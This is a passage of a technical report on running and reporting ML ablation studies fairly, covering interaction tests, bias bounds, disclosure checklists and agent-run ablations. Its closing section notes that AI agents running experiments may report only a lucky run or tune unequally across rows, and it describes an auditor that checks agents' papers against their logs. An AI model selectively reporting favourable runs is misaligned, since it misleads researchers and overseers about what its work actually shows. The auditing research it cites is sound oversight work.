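| Programming | +4.5 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Reasoning on academic questions | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.0 |
| Average | +3.9 | +1.7 | +0.5 |

None of these steps builds on a damaged model, so the sequence is easier to interpret than Abu Ayyash's. The last step measures what the new hyperparameters add once the new data and architecture are in place. Even this measurement is uncertain, because the paper reports no repeated runs for these four versions, and the average gain of 0.5 combines a large improvement in mathematics with losses in programming and reasoning.

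The last step cannot show whether the new hyperparameters are better in general or only suit the new architecture. If the old settings suited the old architecture better than the new one, the new architecture was tested at a disadvantage in the previous step, and part of its contribution would be attributed to the hyperparameters.

One more run could test this, with the new data and hyperparameters but the old architecture. If its score is $x$, the interaction between architecture and hyperparameters is

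$$69.12 - 68.61 - x + 66.95 = 67.46 - x$$

A score near 67.5 would mean the new settings help both architectures equally, and a much lower score would mean they mainly suit the new architecture.

The team predicted the best learning rate and batch size from smaller models, using validation data that included benchmark questions and text chosen because models' losses on it agreed with benchmark rankings. This is a reasonable way to build a better model, but it may make the hyperparameter step look more useful on similar benchmarks than it would be elsewhere.

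### Testing again after each change

An ablation result holds only for the system in which the component was tested, so it can become outdated when that system changes. In Prime Intellect's experiment with AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, the stronger agents repeated their ablations after every merged change and dropped whatever had stopped helping. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new normalisation made them useless.

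Changes that had failed earlier were also worth retesting. Claude Opus 5 retuned β2, an optimizer setting, under a new recipe and set a new record. When single changes stopped helping, Claude Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that made results worse individually but better together. A search that keeps only changes that help on their own would never find such pairs. One late retest accounted for 31 of the 564 steps that Fable 5 saved over the starting recipe.

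Weaker agents discarded gains too small to set a record on their own, and sometimes rejected an idea because of their own bugs. These observations come from reading the agents' records, not from a controlled comparison. The stronger agents also handled noise better, so we can't tell how much of their lead came from retesting.

### Choosing which interactions to test

Ten components have 45 possible pairs, and most teams can test only a few. *Guiding Principles in the Search for Interactions* recommends three rules of thumb from the statisticians Wu and Hamada. The effects of single components tend to matter more than interactions between pairs, which tend to matter more than interactions among larger groups (hierarchy). Usually only a few effects matter (sparsity). An interaction is more likely to matter if its components have effects of their own (heredity). Those effects can be harmful,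 so changes that make results worse individually, like those in Fable 5's pairs, can still be worth testing together. The rules describe tendencies, so they are better for choosing which pairs to test first than for ruling pairs out.

A team with a small budget could proceed as follows:

1. Train the full system, the plain baseline, every single removal and every single addition. With five components, this takes 12 combinations.
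2. For each component, subtract the gain on addition from the drop on removal. If components interact only in pairs, the result is the sum of that component's interactions with all the others. In the invented example, it is 1 − 4 = −3. A result near zero can also mean that a positive and a negative interaction cancel.
3. Choose pairs among the components with the largest differences. Give priority to components that do similar jobs, such as two kinds of normalisation, and to pairs whose result would change which components the team keeps.
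4. Remove both components of each chosen pair from the full system. This takes only one new combination per pair, because the other three scores already exist.
5. Repeat all four combinations with several seeds before relying on the interaction. Detecting an interaction of size $\delta$ with 80% power takes about $32\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs of each.

With five components and four chosen pairs, the step-by-step approach needs 16 combinations, the same as Sengupta's half fraction. The half fraction is then the better choice if the team wants average effects, because it covers all ten pairs and halves the standard error of each interaction. With ten components, the step-by-step approach needs 22 combinations plus one for each chosen pair, while a resolution-5 fraction needs 128.

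The number of seeds a team can run often limits these tests. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.5 points, detecting an interaction of 1 point takes eight runs of each of the four combinations, or 32 in total. A team that cannot do that many runs can still remove both components together and report their joint effect, without estimating how much each contributes.

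## Deciding which conclusions survive in an uneven table

Retraining every row under matched conditions would settle most doubts about an uneven table, but a reader can't do that, and the team that ran the study may no longer have the machines. Both can instead work out how far each flaw could have moved each result, and keep only the conclusions that would survive all of these flaws. Epidemiologists, who often can't run randomised experiments, call this quantitative bias analysis.

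Describing the flaws in words is a weak substitute for estimating their effect. According to *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications*, researchers who only describe them often still favour a real effect as the explanation. The paper recommends quantifying bias especially in studies with narrow confidence intervals, which look convincing but reflect only random error. An ablation table with ten seeds per row and one inherited learning rate has the same problem, because its intervals can be narrow without reflecting any bias from the learning rate.

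### Putting a limit on each bias

1. Describe the ideal comparison. For an ablation, this usually means that both variants have a thorough search, the same hardware and training length, and many seeds.
2. List every way in which each row departs from it.
3. Work out whether each departure makes the component look better or worse than it is.
4. Put a limit on the size of each bias, from a measurement or an argument.
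5. Add the limits and an allowance for noise.
6. Keep the claims that hold everywhere in the resulting range.

The first step, specifying an ideal trial, comes from *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which recommends it because unwritten assumptions tend to be left out of the analysis. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2023) offers a checklist of 41 design choices that can lead to false conclusions, which can be used to list the departures. It includes some that ablation authors easily forget, such as compiler settings and data preprocessing.

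The third step should also separate additive from proportional biases, as *Dietary energy density and adiposity* does. A proportional bias changes the size of an effect but not its direction. If training for half the usual time halves every component's effect, a helpful component still looks helpful. An additive bias, such as a tuning shortfall, can reverse the direction of an effect or make a useless component look useful.

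The best limits on a bias come from a few extra runs on the system itself. When there are no measurements, *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* proposes working through a checklist and then asking experts to mark a plausible range for each bias. The assessors in the dietary study marked ranges that they thought were twice as likely to contain the bias as not. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, doubling the width of such a range gives roughly a 95% range. If nobody has grounds for an estimate, *Principles and framework for assessing the risk of bias*, a guide for environmental reviews, advises against guessing.

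Let $g$ be the printed gain from a component, $b_+$ the most by which biases could have enlarged it, $b_-$ the most by which they could have shrunk it, and $N$ the noise allowance. The true effect then lies between

$$g - b_+ - N \quad\text{and}\quad g + b_- + N$$

The claim that the component helps survives if the lower end is above zero.

### An invented five-row table

Suppose a team publishes this table for a system with four components:

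| Variant | How the team ran it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Tuned, then averaged over three fresh seeds | 82.0 |
| Without A | One run with the full system's settings | 74.0 |
| Without B | One run with the full system's settings | 80.8 |
| Without C | Retuned, then one fresh run, on a slower GPU | 81.6 |
| Without D | Best of ten settings, one run each | 82.5 |

The standard deviation across seeds, $\sigma$, is 0.4 points, estimated from many earlier runs. Comparing a single run with an average of three therefore requires a noise allowance of $1.96 \times 0.4 \times \sqrt{1 + 1/3}$, or 0.9 points.

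Retuning the variant without C raised its score by 1.5 points, so 1.5 is a provisional limit on what the inherited settings cost the variants without A and B. Earlier tests showed that the slower GPU costs 0.5 points. The best of ten equally good runs scores on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, or 0.6 points. With these limits, the ranges are:

| Component | Printed gain | Possible bias | Range for the true effect |
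|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | Up to 1.5 too large | 5.6 to 8.9 |
| B | 1.2 | Up to 1.5 too large | −1.2 to 2.1 |
| C | 0.4 | Up to 0.5 too large | −1.0 to 1.3 |
| D | −0.5 | Up to 0.6 too small | −1.4 to 1.0 |

A improves the score by at least about 5.6 points. The effects of B and C are undecided. The table doesn't establish that D is harmful. The system scored 0.5 points higher without D, but we would expect a lead of 0.6 just from picking the best of ten equal runs.

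The conclusion about A also survives harsher assumptions. If the team had estimated $\sigma$ from only the three runs of the full system, the multiplier would be 4.30 instead of 1.96 and the noise allowance would be 2.0 points, but A would still add at least 4.5 points. With the original noise allowance, the tuning shortfall would have to reach 7.1 points to overturn the claim, nearly five times the shortfall the team measured. Calculating this threshold is useful when nobody has measured a limit on the shortfall, because a reader can often tell that 7 points is implausible without knowing the real figure.

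B's effect can be undecided even if B is more likely to help than harm. Wijesuriya and colleagues draw each bias many times from a plausible distribution, rather than taking its worst case, and look at the spread of corrected results. If every shortfall between 0 and 1.5 is equally likely, B helps in about three-quarters of the draws. A team that has to decide today could reasonably keep B. A paper should not present the 75% as a finding, because it depends on an assumed distribution that nobody has measured.

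### A limit from one row may not hold for another

The 1.5-point shortfall is for one variant, and it may differ for others. Removing C may barely change the best learning rate, while removing A could change it a lot, especially if A is a normalisation layer. Knowing the average bias doesn't solve this problem. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* notes that published measurements of bias in medical studies give averages but not how much the bias varies between studies, and a safe limit for a particular study depends on that variation.

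The same hyperparameter search can also be thorough for one variant and incomplete for another. Wen and colleagues found that as models and datasets grew, the optimizer Kron needed only its learning rate retuned, while Soap also needed a new warm-up and block size. Retuning only the learning rate would therefore give a more reliable limit on tuning's effect for Kron than for Soap.

The limit is noisy too. If the team measured the 1.5-point improvement from one run before retuning and one run after, its 95% range is about 0.4 to 2.6 points. With a limit of 2.6, A still adds at least 4.5 points.

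Biases can also interact. A variant that completes fewer steps on a slow GPU may need a different learning rate, so a tuning shortfall measured on a fast GPU may be wrong for the slow one. The equation at the beginning of the report is exact only if the tuning shortfall is measured on the same hardware that the row ran on.

Wijesuriya and colleagues simulated a study of breastfeeding and asthma with several biases at once. When they corrected for only one bias, the estimated effect was still off by about 50% or more. When they corrected for all of them together, it was off by 5%. In their analysis of real data, the two approaches gave similar results. Joint correction also requires good estimates of the biases, which must come from outside the study's own data.

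### Choosing one extra run

If the team can do one more run, it should use it on B. The reported gains for C and D are smaller than the noise allowance, so those two rows would probably stay undecided even without any bias. B's gain of 1.2 exceeds the allowance of 0.9, so the doubt about tuning is the only reason B is undecided.

The most useful run is probably the variant without B, trained with the settings that worked for the variant without C. If it scores 81.9, B's apparent gain shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.1. If it scores 80.8 again, the evidence for B is stronger but not conclusive, because other settings might raise the variant's score.

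By comparison, testing whether D hurts by 0.5 points, with 80% power, would take about ten runs of each variant. One new run of the winning settings would remove the selection bias but leave most of the noise.

### Adjusting for a difference between runs

If a table contains enough runs, the team can sometimes estimate a bias from the table itself and remove it. Suppose a component adds 0.5 points, a slow GPU costs 2 points, and most of the runs without the component used the slow GPU:

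| Variant | Fast GPU | Slow GPU | Average of all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the component | 82.0 (8 runs) | 80.0 (2 runs) | 81.6 |
| Without it | 81.5 (2 runs) | 79.5 (8 runs) | 79.9 |

The plain averages differ by 1.7 points. Comparing the variants separately on each GPU gives 0.5 both times. This is adjustment by blocks, where a block is a group of runs that share a condition. Regression does the same for several differences at once by fitting an equation such as

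$$\text{score} = \mu + \beta \times \text{component} + \gamma \times \text{slow GPU} + \text{noise}$$

where each label is 1 if the run has that feature and 0 if not. Here the fit gives $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -2$.

Both methods need overlap: the conditions must not coincide completely with the variants. Suppose every run with the component used the fast GPU and every run without it used the slow one. The gap is then 82.0 − 79.5 = 2.5 points. A component worth 0.5 and a GPU penalty of 2 would explain it, but so would a component worth 2.5 and no penalty. No number of extra seeds can distinguish them. (Epidemiologists call the requirement positivity.)

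Partial overlap helps less than you might expect from the number of runs. For example, ten runs with the component might all use the fast GPU, while nine runs without it use the slow GPU and one uses the fast GPU. The regression then estimates the component's effect entirely by comparing that one run with the ten that include the component. Krishnamachari warns more generally that strongly correlated predictors inflate a regression's standard errors.

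The equation also assumes that the slow GPU worsens both variants' results by the same amount. This assumption can fail. In SkyPilot's experiment, some settings ranked differently on H100s and H200s. Checking it requires running both variants on both GPUs.

Adjustment can also remove part of the effect the team wanted to measure. If a component slows each step, a run that uses it completes fewer steps within a time limit. Adjusting for the number of steps then shows whether the component helps at an equal step count, not whether it helps within the time limit.

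Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, used regression to compare a newer way of training a model to summarise news articles with a baseline. Their regression accounts for some articles being harder to summarise than others and can include runs with many different settings. With each method at its best, the newer one scored 44.72 and the baseline 44.15 on a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Across 30 runs with varied settings, the newer method's average fell to 41.06, and the baseline scored higher.

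One hyperparameter, the strength of the new method's extra loss term, accounted for 15% of the variance in the scores. Seeds and the type of random noise the method adds accounted for 1% combined. The reversal is useful to someone who will not tune that hyperparameter, but it depends on the values in the grid. The largest of the three values did worst, and without it the new method might have won again. Regression could not adjust for this because the baseline has no such loss term, so the two methods have no values of that hyperparameter in common.

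### Using only the matched rows

Sometimes it is better to set the unmatched rows aside. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) measured how long Muon and Adam take to adapt a trained model to a new task. When training all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Muon took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as Adam. However, Adam needed too much memory for the standard setup, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and the optimizer's data, so it ran under a system that divides some of that data among the GPUs.

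Two other comparisons used the same system for both optimizers. With LoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices, Muon took 1.1 to 1.2 times as long on the same Llama model. On CLIP, a much smaller model for images and text, Muon took at most 1.2 times as long on a single GPU.

The matched comparisons show that Muon's overhead can be small. They do not establish its overhead for full training of the Llama model, because Muon's extra calculation grows with matrix size, and LoRA's matrices and CLIP are both smaller. The figure of 2.3 to 2.9 does not establish it either, since some of the gap may come from the different systems.

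### Biases that work against the claim

If a bias makes a component look worse than it is, a measured gain from that component is stronger evidence that it helps. Suppose the best of ten settings without D had scored 80.5 instead of 82.5. D's reported gain would be 1.5 points, and selecting the best run without D could only have made that gain too small. After subtracting 0.9 for noise, D would still add at least 0.6 points, whatever the size of the selection bias.

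Biases in opposite directions may not cancel. Suppose a reduced variant inherited its settings from the full system but trained for more steps. The extra steps might have compensated for the poor settings, or they might have made no difference. The lower end of the range should therefore subtract the most that the settings could account for and add nothing back for the steps, unless somebody has measured a minimum for their effect.

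Establishing that a bias really works against the claim also takes care. In the Transformer study by Zhao and colleagues, the shared learning rate was probably too low for the baseline as well as the winners. A component that makes training less sensitive to a bad learning rate might have gained from these poor settings, so the lack of individual tuning doesn't establish that the winners won despite a handicap.

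### Which claims last

Differences between runs weaken some kinds of claim much less than others. The table lists these kinds roughly from most to least durable, with examples from the invented ablation table.

| Kind of claim | Example | Why it lasts or fails |
|---|---|---|
| A whole recipe reaches a score | The full system scores about 82.0 | It needs no comparison between rows |
| A large loss | Removing A costs at least 5.6 points | The loss exceeds any plausible bias |
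| A comparison within a matched subset | Removing A costs more than removing B | Shared conditions largely cancel |
| The same sign in independent setups | None, because there is only one setup | Different setups rarely share the same errors |
| A full ranking | A, then B, C and D | Small biases can swap neighbours |
| A share of the credit | A provides 88% of the gain | An error in any row changes every share |
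| A near-tie with a winner | The system is better without D | The gap is smaller than the possible bias |
| No effect | C does nothing | The whole range must lie close to zero |

The claim about the whole recipe assumes that the team did not choose the recipe by its score on the same test examples. The claim also does not show which component produced the improvement.

Even a large loss can be misleading if the code has a bug. Limits on how much tuning, hardware and noise can change a score don't apply to bugs, which can lower it by any amount. The 16-point drop for Sigmoid Attention in Zhao and colleagues' study is far beyond the noise, but it may come partly from how the code handles short texts. Large gains can be fragile too. The summarisation method that Hagmann and colleagues tested had originally gained 6 points on a dataset of Reddit posts. They could not obtain the original split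 between training and test data, and the large gain disappeared when they used another.

Results that point in the same direction across several setups protect against a bias only if the setups do not share it. Wen and colleagues list nine optimizers whose inventors claimed at least a twofold speedup over AdamW, but many of those papers had used the poorly tuned GPT-3 recipe, so their agreement was weak evidence for the size of the speedup. Agreement across separate codebases and hardware is stronger evidence. For example, Wen and colleagues and *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* both find that Mars improves on AdamW.

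A conclusion about a group of methods often holds across more settings than a ranking within the group. For models with up to 520 million parameters, Wen and colleagues found that optimizers that treat weights as matrices consistently beat those that adjust each weight separately. Within the matrix group, Muon was best at one to four times the Chinchilla amount of training text, and Soap or Kron was best at eight times.

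Even the group claim has limits. At 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the Chinchilla amount of training data, Muon had a slightly lower loss than AdamW but averaged 66.98% on ten downstream tests, against 67.15% for AdamW.

In the invented table, A clearly has the largest effect, because its lowest possible effect is far above the highest for any other component. The order of B, C and D is uncertain, and so is A's share of the total effect. The four printed effects add up to 9.1 points, of which A accounts for 88%, but the ranges allow anything from 56% to more than 100%. Interactions between the components would make the share even harder to interpret.

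Borderline claims can also depend on the statistical method. In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, seven of the 19 changes had significant effects under both the Bonferroni and the Holm correction. Four more were significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings rather than the chance of having any. The largest losses were significant under all three.

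A claim of "no effect" needs its own evidence, since too few runs can also produce a non-significant result. Krishnamachari recommends choosing beforehand the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and claiming equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within that distance of zero. If the team would ignore any effect below 0.5 points, C's interval of −1.0 to 1.3 is too wide to claim equivalence. Even if C has no effect, the team would need about 14 runs of each variant on the same GPU for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

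## Reporting an ablation so that others can judge it

Readers can judge how large the biases in an ablation table could be only if the team reports how it ran each row, and many papers leave this out. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) describes an attempt to replicate the results of 255 papers. It succeeded for 63.5% overall, for 85% when the original authors helped and for 4% when they didn't reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, but missing details probably explain part of the difference.

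### What each row should disclose

| What to disclose | Doubt it removes |
|---|---|
| Search method, ranges and number of trials | Did one variant get a more thorough search? |
| Final hyperparameters | Did the row inherit another variant's settings, or stop at the edge of a range? |
| Code version and the formula of the changed part | Does the row test the component it names? |
| Chips, and versions of the training and scoring software | Did a machine or an upgrade cause the gap? |
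| Steps, tokens and hours | Did one variant train for longer, or more slowly? |
| Number of seeds and what each seed changed | Does the noise estimate leave out a source of variation? |
| Every final score | Is the printed number a lucky run? |
| Failed and excluded runs, with reasons | Does the average hide unstable training? |
| Rule for choosing the checkpoint, and the data it used | Did one row have more chances to score well? |

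Most of this fits in an appendix or a spreadsheet with one line per run. If the search was random, readers can also use the trial scores to draw tuning curves.

The number of runs reported should be the number of models trained independently. Krishnamachari gives the example of a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and reports a tiny standard error, even though the whole run is one experimental unit. Similarly, scoring one trained model on 10,000 test images does not show how much the score would change with another seed.

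Tuning details should be disclosed separately for each row of an ablation table. The NLP Reproducibility Checklist, which language-processing conferences introduced in 2020, has items on the bounds of each hyperparameter, the number of search trials and the settings of the best-performing models, but they are answered only once per paper. A team that tuned only its full system can therefore truthfully answer yes to all three.

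### One row, rewritten

In the invented example from the beginning, the team printed this:

| Variant | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 76.0 |
| Without the extra loss | 74.0 |

Suppose the team gets its machine back and repeats the comparison properly. The new table could look like this:

| Variant | Mean of five runs | Change (95% interval) | Tuning trials | Learning rate | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
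| Full system | 75.9 | | 20 | 0.0008 | 10.0 |
| Without the extra loss | 75.3 | −0.6 (−1.1 to −0.1) | 20 | 0.0004 | 9.6 |

A note under the table would supply the rest:

> We ran 20 random trials of 100,000 steps for each variant, with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 and weight decays from 0.01 to 0.3. We chose the settings on separate validation data. One trial of the full system and three of the reduced variant diverged, all at learning rates above 0.005. We then trained each variant with five new seeds, which changed the initial weights and the data order, and scored the last checkpoint. The full system scored 75.5, 75.6, 75.9, 76.1 and 76.4. Without the extra loss, the scores were 74.9, 75.1, 75.2, 75.5 and 75.8. No final run failed. All runs used eight A100 GPUs and PyTorch 2.8. The 74.0 in our first draft came from one run of 80,000 steps with the full system's learning rate.

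The claimed effect shrinks from 2 points to 0.6, and the note also reports that the extra loss makes training take 4% longer. Readers can check the interval because the note lists every score. The standard error of the difference is 0.23 points, and the multiplier for two groups of five runs is 2.31. The p-value is about 0.03, so the result would no longer pass a Bonferroni correction if the table included a test of even one other component.

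Krishnamachari similarly rewrites a result about job scheduling, replacing a weak claim of a 60% improvement in average delay with a stronger one that reports 30 seeds at each of four workloads, the range of improvements (63% to 92%) and a kind of workload for which the advantage shrinks. A report of an ablation can likewise name a dataset or model size at which removing the component made little difference.

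### How papers tune and repeat their runs

The best-known survey of practice, *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* (Bouthillier and Varoquaux, 2020), asked authors at the two conferences how they had run their experiments. According to *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*, 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 88% of the ICLR papers involved hyperparameter tuning. Only 7% and 6%, respectively, used anything other than manual, grid or random search.

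According to Varoquaux's summary, almost half of the authors who tuned hyperparameters did so by hand. A typical search covered three to five hyperparameters with fewer than 50 training runs. Encouragingly, most authors also tuned their baselines, but the summary doesn't compare that effort with the effort spent tuning their own methods.

Studies typically reported four results per model. If those are four separate training runs, a comparison of two models with 80% power can detect only differences of about two standard deviations or more. Only about half of the studies used a different seed for each experiment. The survey response rates were 36% and 49%, and careful experimenters may have been more willing to answer, so actual practice could have been worse.

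Fostiropoulos and colleagues also say that running fewer than 50 trials and choosing hyperparameters by hand are the norm at top conferences, and warn that this can lead to unreliable conclusions. They cite previous work for the figures, probably the same survey, so this isn't a second measurement.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) cites a 2018 study that found 400 AI papers typically documented only 20% to 30% of the variables needed to reproduce them. In Pape and colleagues' 2026 survey, only about a third of the papers without code named their inference engine.

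### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

NeurIPS rejects papers without a completed checklist before review, and publishes the answers with accepted papers. NeurIPS (2021) took some of its questions from an earlier reproducibility checklist. Three items in the 2026 guidelines bear directly on ablations:

| Item | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental settings | Data splits, hyperparameters and how the authors chose them | Whether every row got its own search |
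| Statistical significance | Error bars or tests, the source of variation they capture, the method and its assumptions | Whether the ablation has any, since only the main claims need them |
| Compute | Type of hardware, compute per run and in total, and whether the project needed more than the paper reports | Whether compared rows used the same machines |

Under the item on significance, authors are also asked to say whether an error bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. With five runs, the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error, so an unlabelled bar is nearly useless.

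*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) is a good example. It states that each seed redraws the data, the splits and the training randomness, and that the intervals come from resampling the seeds 1,000 times. It also reports a test of its intervals on simulated runs, so readers can see that the intervals are slightly too narrow. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 90% of the time with 50 seeds and 93.3% with 200.

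Authors may also answer no. NeurIPS gives "it would be too computationally expensive" as an example of a proper justification for missing error bars, and says that answering no is generally not grounds for rejection. This is reasonable for very large models, but readers can use the compute item to check the justification. If a project used 50,000 GPU-hours in total and each final run took 400, four more baseline runs would have added about 3%.

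### Do checklists change what authors do?

Checklists probably lead authors to report more, though the evidence is weak. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses to the NLP checklist from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed, and found that the accepted papers reported eight of ten items more often. But the rates barely changed across the four conferences.

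The comparison is uneven because researchers read the 50 older papers to see what they contained, whereas the later figures come from authors' own answers, which can be too generous. At NeurIPS 2019, about 40% of authors said they had supplied code, but reviewers confirmed it for only 71.5% of those submissions. Magnusson and colleagues also found that papers whose authors ticked yes for every item had a lower acceptance rate than the trend predicted. They suspect that some of these authors ticked the boxes without checking.

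Pineau and colleagues report that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% at NeurIPS 2018 to about 75% a year later. The conference had introduced a stronger code policy and the mandatory checklist together, so the rise can't be credited to either one alone. Some authors seem to have misunderstood the checklist questions or the need for statistics. In 2019, authors marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions, although they gave theory as the main subject for only 9%.

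Reviewers had mixed opinions of the checklists. At NeurIPS 2019, 34% said the checklist answers helped them evaluate a paper. At two language-processing conferences in 2021, 60% called the checklist somewhat useful and 17% very useful, but these reviewers had a middle option that the NeurIPS reviewers lacked.

Pineau and colleagues cite evidence that a widely used checklist for randomised trials in medicine made reports more complete. They found no conclusive evidence that their own programme in machine learning improved the quality of the papers. Readers can learn from an honestly completed checklist that a team never tuned its baseline, but the baseline will still need tuning.

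### When the runs are too expensive to repeat

The strongest objection to all this is that it takes too much compute. Bouthillier and colleagues concede that repeating the whole procedure over every source of variation is impractical for this reason. A team that can do only one full-size run per row still has several options.

Repeating only the baseline improves every comparison in the ablation table. With three baseline runs, a single run of an equally noisy variant has to differ from their average by about 5.0 estimated standard deviations to pass a 95% threshold, compared with about 3.0 for five baseline runs.

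Small models allow more repeats. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with a tenth of each needs about a hundredth of the compute. A team could train ten small variants with five seeds each for about half the compute of one large run. These runs can show whether an effect is consistent at that size and survives retuning, but they can't be used to estimate the large model's noise. The effect may also shrink with scale, as Muon's advantage did in Wen and colleagues' tests.

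Releasing logs needs almost no extra compute. The most useful file is a plain table with the settings, seed, length and final score of every run, because it remains readable when the code stops working. Code often fails to run. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at security conferences, in which 40% of the papers came with code or other materials and only 44% of those ran successfully.

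The last option is to word the claim to fit the evidence. With only one run per table row, a team can write that "the variant without the component scored 0.4 points lower in a single run." If it repeated runs only for small models, it can say that the component helped in all five pairs of runs at 100 million parameters and that the one comparison of large models showed a difference in the same direction. Calling the component essential would require much more evidence than either case provides. The weaker claims still give other teams a reason to test the component.

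### Ablations that AI agents plan and run

Agents make it cheaper to plan an ablation and to launch hundreds of runs. Two benchmarks test the planning.

Abramovich and Chechik test language models on two tasks. In one, a model reads a paper's method section and proposes up to five ablations. In the other, it reads a full submission and proposes two that are missing. Other models judge whether the proposals match the ablations in the paper or those reviewers requested. The best system found 45% of the expected ablations, averaged over the two tasks. Ten doctoral students also each planned ablations for one paper. On a score that combines how many proposals were right with how many expected ablations were found, the students got 0.66 and the best model 0.43. Models were better at proposing to remove a component than at suggesting a sensible replacement.

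*ABGEN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,500 examples from 807 language-processing papers. Each example gives the model a component to test, and the model has to design the experiment. Experts rated the designs from 1 to 5 on importance, agreement with the paper's setup, and clarity and consistency. The best model averaged 4.11, compared with 4.80 for human experts. Newer models may do better on both benchmarks.

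Neither benchmark specifically tests whether a plan controls confounds. In AblationBench, a proposal matches if it changes the same part of the method in a similar way. A plan with one seed and an inherited learning rate can therefore get full marks, and adding a fair hyperparameter search wouldn't raise its score. AbGen comes closer, because a design loses points if it contradicts the main experiment or is too vague to repeat. But its criteria don't cover tuning budgets, seeds or matched hardware, and the experimental procedures in its reference answers average only 73 words, which leaves little room for them.

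Automatic grading would not fill the gap yet. AbGen's main automatic judge rated the best systems' designs about as highly as those of human experts, while expert graders saw a clear difference. Across 14 judging models, the correlation with human scores on individual designs never exceeded 0.48.

Human feedback works better. Zhao, Chen and colleagues had experts comment, in at most 50 words, on 20 poor designs from each of two models. GPT-4o's average score on these cases rose from 2.7 to 4.5. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the researchers had picked unusually bad attempts, but 4.5 is well above GPT-4o's usual 3.8. A researcher could use a comment of that length to ask for equal hyperparameter searches and three seeds.

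When an agent runs the experiments, the main worry is that the paper reports a lucky run. If scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best of 200 runs will be about 1.1 points above the average.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) gives its auditor the agent's finished paper, every configuration the agent tried, the code and the execution logs, so that the auditor can check whether the paper reports only the run with the best test score. An ablation needs the same record for each row of its table, including the order of the runs and the changes between them, because the agent may have kept tuning the full system while running each reduced variant once.

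The people who publish a log can also edit it or leave runs out. Keita and Homan propose that an independent service record each run as it ends, including failed and interrupted ones, and sign the record so that later changes can be detected. Readers could then see how many runs took place and how many the team kept. The service would miss any run made outside it. Its signatures also wouldn't show that a comparison was fair, because they would prove which computation produced a number but not whether the baseline had a decent learning rate.
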